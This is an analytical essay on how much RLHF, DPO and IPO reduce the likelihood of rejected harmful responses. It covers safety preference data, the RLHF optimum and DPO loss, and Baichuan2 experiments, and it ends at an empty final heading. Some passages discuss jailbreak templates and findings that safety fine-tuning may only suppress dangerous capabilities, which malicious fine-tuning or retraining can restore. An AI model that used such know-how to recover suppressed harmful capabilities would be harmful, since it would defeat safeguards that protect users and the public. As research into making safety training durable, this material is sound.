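# How much preference optimization lowers the likelihood of rejected harmful responses

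## Response likelihoods and preference training

Preference optimization methods train a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example contains a prompt and two answers to it, with the better one labeled the chosen response and the other the rejected response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model first learns from these comparisons to score answers, and the language model then trains to earn high scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. Developers use both methods to make chat models more helpful and to make them refuse dangerous requests. In safety training, the rejected response is often a harmful text, which training is supposed to make less probable. But a model's probabilities for all possible answers sum to one, so any probability the harmful text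 loses goes to other answers, some of which may also be harmful.

### The probability of an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and whatever text already follows it, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To produce an answer, software draws a token from that distribution, appends it, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is therefore a product, with each token's probability computed from the tokens before it:

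P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) represents text generation as a tree in which each branch is a token and each leaf is a complete answer. An answer's probability is the product of the token probabilities along the path from the root to its leaf. Index-1.9B, a small Chinese and English model described in *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), has a compact vocabulary of 65,029 tokens, yet its tree contains about 10⁴⁸¹ different sequences of 100 tokens.

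Almost every token probability in the product is below one, so long answers have tiny probabilities. If each token of a 100-token answer had a probability of one half, the answer would have a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Researchers take the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum measured in nats. The 100-token answer has a log-likelihood of −69 nats, and a 300-token answer with the same probability per token has −208. Values of this size are normal for fluent text. A polite refusal can score −60 nats because there are so many other ways to word it.

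Changes in log-likelihood are easier to interpret than absolute levels. A fall of 1 nat divides a text's probability by about 2.7, and a fall of 10 nats divides it by about 22,000. Small changes per token can add up to a large drop for the whole text. If every token of a 200-token answer becomes about 10% less probable, the answer's log-likelihood falls by about 20 nats, which divides its probability by nearly 500 million.

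### The order of training

Preference training comes late. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a vast body of text, and it acquires most of its knowledge there, often including knowledge with dangerous uses. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) follows, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers to given prompts. Only then does training on comparisons begin. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, sets out the recipe that was standard when ChatGPT appeared: about 10,000 examples for SFT, about 100,000 prompts with compared answers for the reward model, and about 100,000 more for the reinforcement learning. (The paper on InstructGPT, the OpenAI model behind the recipe, used 33,000 and 31,000 prompts for the last two steps.)

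Li and colleagues pretrained Index-1.9B on 2.8 trillion tokens, fine-tuned it on fewer than 100,000 examples, and then ran one pass of DPO over more than 100,000 preference pairs, which covered writing and instruction following as well as safety.

Newer training recipes have more steps. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are all public. The base models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtrained" on another 100 billion, and then trained to handle long documents. The versions for users then went through SFT, DPO and a round of reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. According to Lambert, the leading commercial models as of 2026 go through many rounds of post-training, and their makers do not publish full details.

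Researchers usually measure the effect of preference training against a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from just before that stage. The reference model has normally been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the SFT data may already contain refusals. *Olmo 3*'s midtraining data also included instructions and worked reasoning, so its model had trained on more than ordinary web text even before SFT. A harmful answer can therefore lose much of its probability before preference training starts, and a comparison with the reference model will miss that drop.

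### What a safety pair contains

In a standard safety preference pair, the chosen response is a refusal and the rejected response is a harmful answer. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a similar data set, which pairs safe chosen responses with unsafe rejected ones for harmful prompts. The developers obtained some of the unsafe responses with jailbreak templates, which are prompt wordings that get around a model's safety training, and others by prompting models directly and using a classifier to select the harmful outputs. For harmless prompts, the rejected responses are needless refusals, so the data set pushes down the likelihood of harmful answers for some prompts and of refusals for others.

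The source of the answers also varies. On-policy pairs hold answers written by the model being trained, while off-policy pairs take them from elsewhere, such as human writers or other models. Li and colleagues tried both sources for the chosen response. For the prompt "How do I create a harmful computer virus?", the human-written refusal was a stock apology. The SFT model, when instructed to refuse, declined, explained what viruses do and suggested learning how to guard against them. The rejected response was the SFT model's own answer. Li and colleagues kept the model-written refusals because the human-written ones were very improbable under the SFT model, and training towards them made the model refuse too often and lose other skills.

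Many preference pairs do not combine a safe chosen response with an unsafe rejected one. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label every response in two widely used collections as safe or unsafe. Only 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs (11.8%) had that combination. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82.2% of the chosen responses were unsafe, because annotators had marked the safer of two responses and often both were bad. In the single-turn part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe, because the label reflects helpfulness. One prompt asks for a senator's home address, and the rejected response is the refusal. These shares depend on one automated judge, which seems to be a little lenient. In a blind check of 200 model outputs, two of the researchers found 112 unsafe, while the judge found 100. The true share of safe rejected responses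 may be somewhat lower, though hardly low enough to change the overall finding.

Pairs of two refusals are especially common when the model in training is already fairly safe. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt from both Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, chat models already trained to refuse. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, and a reward model's scores determined which one was labeled preferred. In such a pair, training aims to make one of the refusals less likely, and there is no harmful text to push down.

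Some developers filter preference pairs for contrast between the chosen and rejected responses. For the Japanese model family in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the team sampled four answers per prompt, had a judge model score them, and paired the best with the worst. It kept a safety pair only if the best answer scored above 3 and the gap was at least 1 point. This removes ties, but the rejected response can still be a refusal that is worded less well than the chosen one. Lambert describes how *Olmo 3* gets contrast from model size instead. Its chosen responses came from a model with 32 billion parameters and its rejected ones from a model with 0.6 billion, so "rejected" mostly means "written by a weaker model". A drop in the likelihood of rejected responses during training is therefore evidence about harmful responses only if someone has checked what the rejected responses contain.

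### One harmful text and all harmful texts

A fall in the log-likelihood of a harmful rejected response is different from a fall in the total probability that the model answers that prompt harmfully. This total is the sum of the probabilities of all the harmful answers the model could write. In the tree of Nazeri and colleagues, it is the sum of the probabilities of all leaves that a judge would label harmful. There are too many leaves to visit them all, but adding up the probabilities of some of the harmful ones gives a lower bound on the total.

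The probability of a single listed text gives an extremely weak bound on the total probability of harmful answers. A harmful answer at −150 nats has a probability of roughly 10⁻⁶⁵, and reducing it to zero would not noticeably change the total unless other harmful answers also became less likely. Listed texts are useful to track as a sample, and a fall in their likelihood is informative to the extent that the likelihood of unlisted harmful texts falls too.

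Researchers usually estimate the total probability of a harmful answer by drawing many answers and having a judge label each one. Nazeri and colleagues point out that this probability is rarely zero, even in models with safety training. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports prompts for which a harmful answer turns up only after 10,000 or more draws. A test with one draw per prompt would almost always record such a prompt as safe.

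### Reweighting, suppression and removal

An invented example shows how much the two quantities can differ. A prompt has only four possible answers: refusals A and B, and harmful texts C and D. The single training pair has A as the chosen response and C as the rejected response. The table gives the probabilities before training and after two kinds of change.

| Answer | Before | After suppression | After reweighting |
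|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal A (chosen) | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.485 |
| Refusal B | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.485 |
| Harmful text C (rejected) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmful text D (in no pair) | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Total harmful probability | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.03 |

C falls from 0.20 to 0.02 in both outcomes, a drop of 2.3 nats. Under suppression, the total harmful probability still rises from 30% to 44%, because D gains the probability that C and the refusals lose. A's lead over C also grows in both outcomes, by 2.1 nats under suppression and 2.6 under reweighting, so a researcher who compared only A and C would record success either way. The one warning sign is that A becomes less probable under suppression. The chosen response often becomes less probable in practice, and researchers call this likelihood displacement. Lambert notes that DPO tends to lower the probability of both responses, the rejected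 one more.

Reweighting scales each response's probability according to its reward, so the odds between equally rewarded responses stay the same. In the table, the two refusals share one reward and the two harmful texts, C and D, share a lower one. C is twice as probable as D both before and after training, and D's probability falls tenfold even though no preference pair contained it. If training reweights responses, the probability of a paraphrase of a rejected text should fall by the same factor as that of the text itself, provided both earn the same reward. This prediction is difficult to test because a reward model may well score the two texts differently, and unequal falls would then be weak evidence against reweighting.

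Suppression lowers the probability of particular responses without controlling where that probability goes. The table shows an unlucky case. The probability that C lost could just as easily have gone to the refusals, and someone who looked only at C could not tell which outcome had occurred.

Neither kind of change implies that training has removed the model's ability to produce the harmful text, although this third claim often accompanies the other two. If training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.5 to 0.0005 and leaves the model's predictions for every later token unchanged, the product rule implies that the log-probability of the whole answer falls by 6.9 nats. The model is still as likely as before to produce the rest of the answer once it has the first token.

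Removal needs a different test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, proposes that restoring the capability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. (The report uses the term "capability suppression", which also covers partial success.) In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) apply a similar test, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. They compared models by how much further training on medical papers each needed to match a model that had learned from unfiltered data. Unlearning methods applied after pretraining can be undone quickly. Filtering the medical text out of pretraining held up better, and at 1 billion parameters, training actively against that text during pretraining increased the amount of further training needed more than twentyfold over filtering alone.

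*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, relays the view that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" that suppresses capabilities without removing them. The review contrasts this with 6.9-billion-parameter models whose developers had filtered the pretraining data. Those models were still resistant after 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning on texts about biological threats.

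*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) separates a treatment's immediate effect from its durability. It tests durability both by retraining on the data that first produced the bad behaviour and by training on reasoning problems. The second is the better test of whether the behaviour was removed, because reasoning problems don't teach it, so if it comes back, the model must have kept it.

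### A measurable question

The measured effect of preference optimization on the likelihood of harmful answers depends on which texts a study counts and which two models it compares. The texts may be the rejected responses in the training pairs, paraphrases of them, harmful answers to new prompts, or everything harmful that the model might write. The choice of models matters because the fall from the pretrained model to the finished one can differ from the fall during DPO alone, and later fine-tuning can reverse part of either. Researchers also have to establish where the probability went by measuring answers outside the pair, including refusals and other harmful texts. For example, if rejected responses fell by 30 nats from the SFT model during DPO, the model could be safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the probability moved to refusals or to other harmful answers.

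## How large a drop the training objectives imply

The training objective implies how far the likelihood of a harmful answer should fall if training fully achieves it. For RLHF, the likelihood should fall by a specific amount that depends on the reward, β and how often the reference model already refused. DPO starts from the same formula, but on typical preference data its loss keeps falling until the rejected response has zero probability.

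### The optimum of RLHF

In RLHF, the reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Training searches for the distribution over answers, written π, that maximizes the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, π_ref:

(average of r(x, y) over answers drawn from π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence here is the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x), again over answers drawn from π. An answer that the trained model has almost stopped producing therefore adds almost nothing to the penalty. As a result, the penalty limits new behaviour much more than it limits the loss of old behaviour.

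Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, derive the optimum in a few lines. They define a new distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. With this definition, the training objective for a prompt becomes:

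β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

This formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and that control theorists derived it in the 2000s. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read it as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Under either reading, the formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

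Taking logarithms gives the change in an answer's log-likelihood:

log π*(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

Since Z(x) is an average of exp(r/β), log Z(x) lies between the lowest and highest values of r/β. If the reward is bounded, an answer's log-likelihood therefore cannot rise or fall by more than the range of the rewards divided by β.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference model's answers to a dangerous request fall into three groups. Refusals have probability 0.30 and a reward of 1, harmful answers have probability 0.60 and a reward of −1, and other answers, such as off-topic replies, have probability 0.10 and a reward of 0. The table gives the optimum for two values of β, with changes in nats.

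| Answers | Reward | Before | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Change | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1 | 0.30 | 0.924 | +1.1 | 0.99998 | +1.2 |
| Harmful | −1 | 0.60 | 0.034 | −2.9 | 0.000000004 | −18.8 |
| Other | 0 | 0.10 | 0.042 | −0.9 | 0.000015 | −8.8 |

At β = 0.5, log Z is 0.87, so the log-probability of harmful answers changes by −1/0.5 − 0.87, or about −2.9 nats, which leaves them with 3.4% of the probability. At β = 0.1, log Z is 8.8 and the fall is 18.8 nats, which leaves them with about 4 in a billion. The reward range limits the fall to 4 nats at β = 0.5 and 20 nats at β = 0.1. Refusals gain little in both cases because their probability cannot exceed one. Other answers have a neutral reward but also become less likely, by 8.8 nats at β = 0.1, because refusals score higher.

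The drop also depends on the starting probabilities. If refusals had started at a probability of 0.001 and harmful answers at 0.899, the log-probability of harmful answers would fall by 13.1 nats at β = 0.1, leaving them a probability of about 2 in a million.

The figure of 4 in a billion depends on the reward model scoring every harmful answer at −1. If it wrongly gives a reward of 1 to answers that make up a thousandth of the harmful probability, their probability starts at 0.0006 and grows along with that of the refusals, to about 0.002. The total harmful probability is then also about 0.002, or 1 in 500, and reducing β would not lower it. At small β, the total depends almost entirely on the reward model's scoring errors, even though the log-probabilities of correctly scored harmful answers can still fall by 18 nats or more.

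### From the optimum to the DPO loss

Rearranging the formula for the optimum expresses the reward in terms of the model:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Rafailov and colleagues connect rewards with human choices using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons. It assumes that a rater prefers one answer to another with probability σ(difference in reward), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). In the worked example, the refusal's reward is 2 higher than the harmful answer's, so raters would choose the refusal 88% of the time.

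Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so they share the term β log Z(x), and it cancels in the subtraction. Write Δ for an answer's change in log-likelihood from the reference model. The DPO loss for one pair is then:

−log σ(β × (Δ of the chosen response − Δ of the rejected response))

The expression inside σ is the margin. The cancellation of Z(x) makes DPO practical, because Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers, which nobody can compute. But Z(x) also linked each answer to all the others. Rafailov and colleagues show that losing it does no harm in principle, because adding the same amount to every answer's reward changes neither the preferences nor the optimum. A model that matches the reward differences among all answers must be π*, since its probabilities sum to one, but real data sets compare only a few answers per prompt.

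For a single pair, the loss constrains only the difference between the changes in log-likelihood of the chosen and rejected responses. A margin of 1.0 at β = 0.1 means that these changes differ by 10 nats. The chosen response could rise by 2 nats while the rejected one falls by 8, or they could fall by 20 and 30 nats respectively. The loss is 0.31 in both cases, but in the second the chosen response becomes almost 500 million times less probable.

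*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls this problem "likelihood underdetermination" and points out that a pair's influence on training fades once its margin is large, whatever the two absolute probabilities are. If the chosen response's probability has fallen by then, training on that pair does little to raise it again. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, add that the loss has a steeper gradient with respect to the rejected response's probability than the chosen one's, by the ratio of the chosen probability to the rejected one, and they use this to explain why rejected responses fall so fast. However, the gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal in size, so the loss alone does not explain why one log-probability should move further than the other.

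### Converting logged rewards

DPO software reports progress as implicit rewards. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a widely used open-source training library, defines the logged reward for rejected responses as β times the mean difference between their log-probabilities under the trained model and the reference model. Dividing this reward by β gives the change in nats, and raising e to the size of that change gives the factor by which the probability fell.

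| Logged rejected reward | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 5 nats, a factor of 148 | 1 nat, a factor of 2.7 |
| −1 | 10 nats, a factor of 22,000 | 2 nats, a factor of 7.4 |
| −3 | 30 nats, a factor of 10 trillion | 6 nats, a factor of 403 |

A log is therefore impossible to interpret without its β. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. Thinking Machines' *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, a guide for users of its training service, also recommends starting at 0.1.

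These factors describe whole responses, so a small change per token can produce a very large factor. The logged number is also a mean over many responses of different lengths, so a few long responses whose likelihood fell steeply can account for much of it.

The implicit reward also differs from the reward model's score because it leaves out β log Z. If training reached the optimum in the worked example at β = 0.1, the logged rewards would be about +0.12 for refusals and −1.88 for harmful answers, compared with true rewards of 1 and −1. The margin would still be 2. Successful training should therefore produce a chosen reward close to zero when the reference model already refuses fairly often.

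### Unanimous preferences and the IPO target

When every label favors the same answer, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero. It is 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. If ten raters compared the same two answers and split eight to two, the loss on the two minority labels would rise with the margin, and the total loss would be lowest at a margin of log(8/2), about 1.4. That margin corresponds to 14 nats at β = 0.1.

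*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that if one answer always beats another, the Bradley–Terry model requires its reward to be infinitely higher. The optimum then gives the losing answer zero probability, however large β is. This can happen even when people disagree about which answer is better. If 80% of people would prefer one answer, a few labels may still all agree, and a pair with only one label has no disagreement to record.

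Safety data sets fit this description well, since a harmful text usually appears in only one pair, as the rejected response. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, for pairs that share no responses and a model with a separate parameter for every response. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the rejected responses have zero probability and the chosen ones have any probability above zero. Such a model could put nearly all its probability on texts that appear nowhere in the training data. Raising β slows the approach to this minimum but doesn't change where the minimum is.

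Fisch and colleagues argue that a network with billions of parameters and far fewer training pairs nearly satisfies their assumption. That seems plausible for the training pairs, but the assumption is still an idealization. The network uses the same parameters for every pair, so contradictory labels on similar pairs can keep a margin small.

RLHF has the same weakness in theory, because its reward model learns from the same unanimous labels. Azar and colleagues observe that the reward model underfits these labels in practice, and developers also regularize it. Its scores therefore stay finite, as does the drop in likelihood they imply.

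Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) to get a finite drop without a reward model. IPO replaces the unbounded reward with the probability that an answer would beat a randomly drawn alternative. That reward lies between 0 and 1, so at the optimum no answer moves by more than 1/β nats. The loss for one pair is:

(Δ of the chosen response − Δ of the rejected response − 1/(2β))²

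IPO's target gap is 5 nats at β = 0.1 and 1 nat at β = 0.5, and overshooting it raises the loss. Suppose two answers start with a probability of 0.5 each, and raters always prefer the first. DPO drives the second answer's probability to zero at any β, while IPO at β = 0.1 lowers it to 0.0067, a fall of 4.3 nats. In small simulations with three possible answers, Azar and colleagues found that when an answer never won a comparison, DPO drove its probability towards zero at every β they tried, while IPO kept it closer to its starting value when β was large.

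*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) cites the same boundedness when it presents an IPO-based form of safety training. But the fixed target has drawbacks. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that every pair gets the same target whatever the true difference in quality, so IPO pushes two nearly equal refusals as far apart as a refusal and a set of bomb-making instructions. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that the target is relative to the reference model's ranking. If a harmful answer starts 20 nats more probable than the refusal, meeting the target at β = 0.1 still leaves the harmful answer 15 nats ahead.

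Like DPO, IPO does not constrain the absolute probabilities of answers. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO keeps the ratio between two answers' probabilities close to the reference ratio without keeping either probability close to its starting value. Azar and colleagues give an example with three answers, where the data compare only the first two. Every distribution with the right ratio between those two minimizes the loss, whatever probability it gives the third.

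### Why training stops short of the optimum

The derivation of π* assumes that training can set the probability of each answer independently. But a real model uses the same parameters for all answers, so an update that lowers the probability of one also changes the probabilities of others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) analyses what happens when a model cannot represent the true reward exactly. DPO then fits the closest reward that the model can represent, where closeness depends on how often each pair appears in the data. The trained model can reverse some preferences or get a lower average reward than it did before training.

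Fisch and colleagues analyze an extreme case in which a toy model scores a text only by how often each token appears. When DPO trains this model on a single pair, an upper limit on the chosen response's probability falls steadily. Probability shifts towards strings that repeat the token most over-represented in the chosen response compared with the rejected one.

Reinforcement learning has a different obstacle, because it learns from answers that the model samples. Once harmful answers make up 1 in 10 million, a run that samples a million answers to such prompts will probably contain none. Training then has no direct evidence to lower their probability further, although the optimum in the worked example is about 25 times lower. Very small values of β widen this gap. An example Hugging Face configuration for training on reasoning tasks sets the KL coefficient to 0.001, so a reward difference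 of 1 corresponds to 1,000 nats. No finite run is likely to get near that, so the length of training and the learning rate determine the actual change more than β does.

DPO also pushes the likelihood of rejected responses towards zero. Each pair's influence on the update is proportional to σ(−margin), which is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. Progress therefore slows sharply as the margin grows, and developers usually stop after a few passes over the data. A reported drop in rejected likelihood under DPO is thus only part of the fall towards zero, and another pass over the same pairs could well make it larger.

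### Signs of reweighting

According to the formula for the optimum, the change in each answer's log-likelihood for a given prompt should be linear in its reward, with slope 1/β, so equally rewarded texts should fall by the same number of nats. If a rejected text falls by 30 nats and a paraphrase with the same reward falls by 3, training has suppressed that text rather than reweighted answers by reward. But at β = 0.1, a reward difference of only 0.3 is enough to justify a 3-nat difference in the fall, which is a factor of 20 in probability.

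Reweighting preserves the odds between equally rewarded refusals, so comparing those odds before and after training provides another check. Suppression can change these odds, for instance by making refusals that share wording with a rejected text less likely. This check needs no harmful texts, only several acceptable answers of similar quality.

Reweighting by a bounded reward can lower a response's log-probability by at most the reward range divided by β, and further training doesn't lower it more once the model reaches the optimum. If the drop exceeds this limit or grows with every pass over the data, the DPO loss on unanimous pairs explains it better than any fixed reward does.

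A fall in the chosen response's likelihood is harder to interpret. Reweighting never lowers the probability of the answers with the highest reward, so a fall in the best refusals is evidence against reweighting. But a chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one, so its likelihood can fall under reweighting too. Suppose a pair from the worked example has an off-topic reply as the chosen response and a harmful answer as the rejected one. At β = 0.1, perfect reweighting lowers their log-likelihoods by 8.8 and 18.8 nats respectively, while almost all the probability goes to refusals. Suppression that moved probability to other harmful texts could also produce two falls 10 nats apart. Many of the chosen responses in public safety data are themselves unsafe, and their likelihood ought to fall.

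## Baichuan2: rejected answers fall first and fastest

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers in a pair, so researchers have to measure which answer's likelihood changes. Yan and colleagues did this for the 13- and 33-billion-parameter versions of Baichuan2, a family of Chinese and English models. Their pairs contained solutions to mathematics problems, so none of their likelihood figures concern harmful text. They predicted that the likelihood of rejected responses would drop sharply, that training would degrade into only lowering that likelihood, and that the lost probability would spread to responses outside the data.

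### A toy model with ten responses

Yan and colleagues first tested these predictions on a small three-layer network that assigns probabilities to ten possible responses for each of four prompts. Four of the responses are chosen, four are rejected, and two never appear in the preference data. Each chosen or rejected response starts with a probability of 0.12, and each unseen one starts at 0.02.

Over 500 epochs of DPO, the chosen responses at first became more probable while the rejected ones fell sharply. Later the chosen responses declined too, and the unseen responses gained the probability that both groups lost. To imitate off-policy data, Yan and colleagues gave some responses an initial probability of 0.02 instead of 0.12. The unseen responses gained least when the chosen and rejected responses all started at 0.12, and in that case the probability of the best response peaked at about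 0.6.

The toy model exaggerates the effect, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, because it trains on the same few pairs hundreds of times. It also starts with only 4% of the probability on unseen responses, whereas a language model puts almost all of it on texts outside the training pairs.

### Log-probabilities before and after DPO

In the experiments on real models, Yan and colleagues varied the source of each answer. Baichuan2-33B wrote eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and worst, giving 5,826 on-policy pairs. The off-policy chosen responses were the data set's own solutions, and the off-policy rejected responses came from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Training lasted one epoch at β = 0.1. The table gives average log-probabilities per token, in nats.

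| Model and source of answers | Chosen, before → after | Change | Rejected, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, both on-policy | −0.9181 → −0.9681 | −0.0500 | −0.9393 → −0.9982 | −0.0589 |
| 13B, only rejected on-policy | −1.6776 → −1.6265 | +0.0511 | −0.9238 → −1.2293 | −0.3055 |
| 13B, only chosen on-policy | −0.9461 → −0.8786 | +0.0675 | −1.7110 → −1.8848 | −0.1738 |
| 13B, both off-policy | −1.7468 → −1.6617 | +0.0851 | −1.7110 → −1.8265 | −0.1155 |
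| 33B, both on-policy | −0.3603 → −0.3629 | −0.0026 | −0.3634 → −0.3670 | −0.0036 |
| 33B, only rejected on-policy | −1.4314 → −1.2734 | +0.1580 | −0.3525 → −0.4254 | −0.0729 |
| 33B, only chosen on-policy | −0.3460 → −0.3439 | +0.0021 | −1.1204 → −1.4333 | −0.3129 |
| 33B, both off-policy | −1.2838 → −1.2273 | +0.0565 | −1.1451 → −1.2234 | −0.0783 |

The likelihood of the rejected response fell in all eight runs, and in seven it changed more than that of the chosen response. In both models, the rejected response's likelihood fell least when both responses were on-policy. For a 200-token response, the 33B model's drop in that setting amounts to 0.7 nats, which halves the probability. When only the chosen response was on-policy, the drop amounts to 63 nats.

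The likelihood of the chosen response fell only when both answers were on-policy, the setting where the toy model showed the mildest problems. Yan and colleagues' explanation for such drops is that two answers to the same prompt often share words and patterns, so lowering the likelihood of one also lowers the likelihood of the other. That may apply here, since two answers from the same model probably share more than most pairs do.

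A small fall can also mean that the model learned little from the pairs. In the 33B model, the per-token gap between the chosen and rejected answers widened by only 0.001 nats when both were on-policy, compared with 0.315 when only the chosen answer was. Off-policy pairs are easier to separate because the two answers differ in style as well as quality.

Yan and colleagues argue that the slow fall explains why on-policy training gave the best test results. With on-policy pairs, the share of problems on which the 33B model earned full marks rose from 25.7% to 29.9%. The other three settings reached 28.2% to 29.2%, with higher scores where the fall was smaller. The 13B results fit this explanation less well. On-policy pairs again did best, raising the score from 6.0% to 7.9%, but among the other three settings, the one with the largest fall scored highest (4.8%) and the one with the smallest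 fall scored lowest (3.2%).

The 13B runs labeled on-policy were also not fully on-policy, because they reused the 33B model's answers. Yan and colleagues justify the reuse on the grounds that the two models share training data. The 13B model assigned those answers a log-probability of about −0.92 nats per token, compared with −0.36 from the 33B model that wrote them. It still assigned them a much higher probability than the data set's solutions. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) reports a similar pattern on 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a large collection of compared answers, where every starting model tested assigned its own answers a higher probability than off-policy ones.

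### Does the rejected response's gradient run away?

Yan and colleagues attribute the fast fall to the loss's steeper gradient in the rejected response's probability, π⁻, than in the chosen one's, π⁺:

(∂loss/∂π⁻) / (∂loss/∂π⁺) = −π⁺/π⁻

If π⁺ is 0.5 and π⁻ is 0.001, the loss changes 500 times as fast with π⁻ as with π⁺. When β is below 1 and π⁻ approaches zero, the gradient for the rejected response grows without limit, while the gradient for the chosen response approaches zero. Yan and colleagues conclude that DPO loses its ability to steer the chosen response.

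But training does not adjust π⁻ directly. It adjusts the network's parameters, and the size of the resulting update depends on the gradients with respect to the log-probabilities. Multiplying each gradient above by its own probability gives these:

∂loss/∂log π⁺ = −β × σ(−margin)

∂loss/∂log π⁻ = +β × σ(−margin)

The gradients with respect to the two answers' log-probabilities are equal and opposite, and both shrink as the margin grows. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) write out the parameter update in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, and it gives both answers the same weight. The runaway gradient therefore comes from differentiating with respect to π⁻ instead of its logarithm. A steep slope in π⁻ has little effect when π⁻ is tiny.

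Yan and colleagues also recorded gradients during on-policy training and found that the gradient for the rejected response grew while the one for the chosen response hardly changed. But they took these gradients with respect to the probabilities, so the formula already implies this growth once π⁻ falls. In an appendix, they calculate the gradients for single tokens, find that they are on the same scale for both responses, and concede that DPO may not be numerically unstable at that level.

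The token-level calculation still leaves one asymmetry. The size of the gradient on a training token's raw score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. This factor is 0.01 for a chosen token whose probability has risen to 0.99, and 0.99 for a rejected token whose probability has dropped to 0.01. Log-probability can't rise above zero but can fall without limit, so the rejected response has more room to move, even as the overall weight on the pair shrinks.

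### The comparison with reward models

According to Yan and colleagues, RLHF avoids these problems because a reward model's gradients are balanced. For a pair with scores r⁺ and r⁻, the gradients are equal and opposite, −σ(r⁻ − r⁺) and +σ(r⁻ − r⁺). But DPO's gradients have exactly this form with respect to its implicit rewards, so the paper is comparing gradients with respect to scores for RLHF with gradients with respect to raw probabilities for DPO. A better reason to expect a difference is that a reward model's scores, unlike probabilities, need not sum to one, so lowering one score does not require raising others.

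Yan and colleagues trained Baichuan2-33B with DPO and as a reward model on the same general preference data, then tracked how often each version ranked the chosen response above the rejected one on held-out pairs. The reward model's accuracy fluctuated much less. On the mathematics pairs, DPO ranked the chosen response higher in every training pair by the second epoch, which they interpret as overfitting. In a separate test on writing poems and slogans, a model trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, beat the DPO model on six of seven measures.

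### Evidence of a shift to unseen answers

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, looked for the dispersion in a real language model. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, which is again general rather than safety data. The log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers fell, and the rejected answer's fell more steeply. The log of their combined probability also fell, and Cho and colleagues infer that probability moved to responses outside the data.

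The inference is correct but doesn't show how large the shift is, because two long answers hold a negligible share of all probability. The shift would be noticeable only if many similar texts also became less probable, which Cho and colleagues consider likely but did not measure. A sample from the trained model is better evidence. Asked to solve x² + 3 = 12, the model wrote an opening sentence and then repeated one line of algebra over and over. Its average KL divergence from the reference model had reached 372. This is one prompt after extreme training, but it shows probability moving to text that no rater would have preferred.

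### DPO and PPO on safety data

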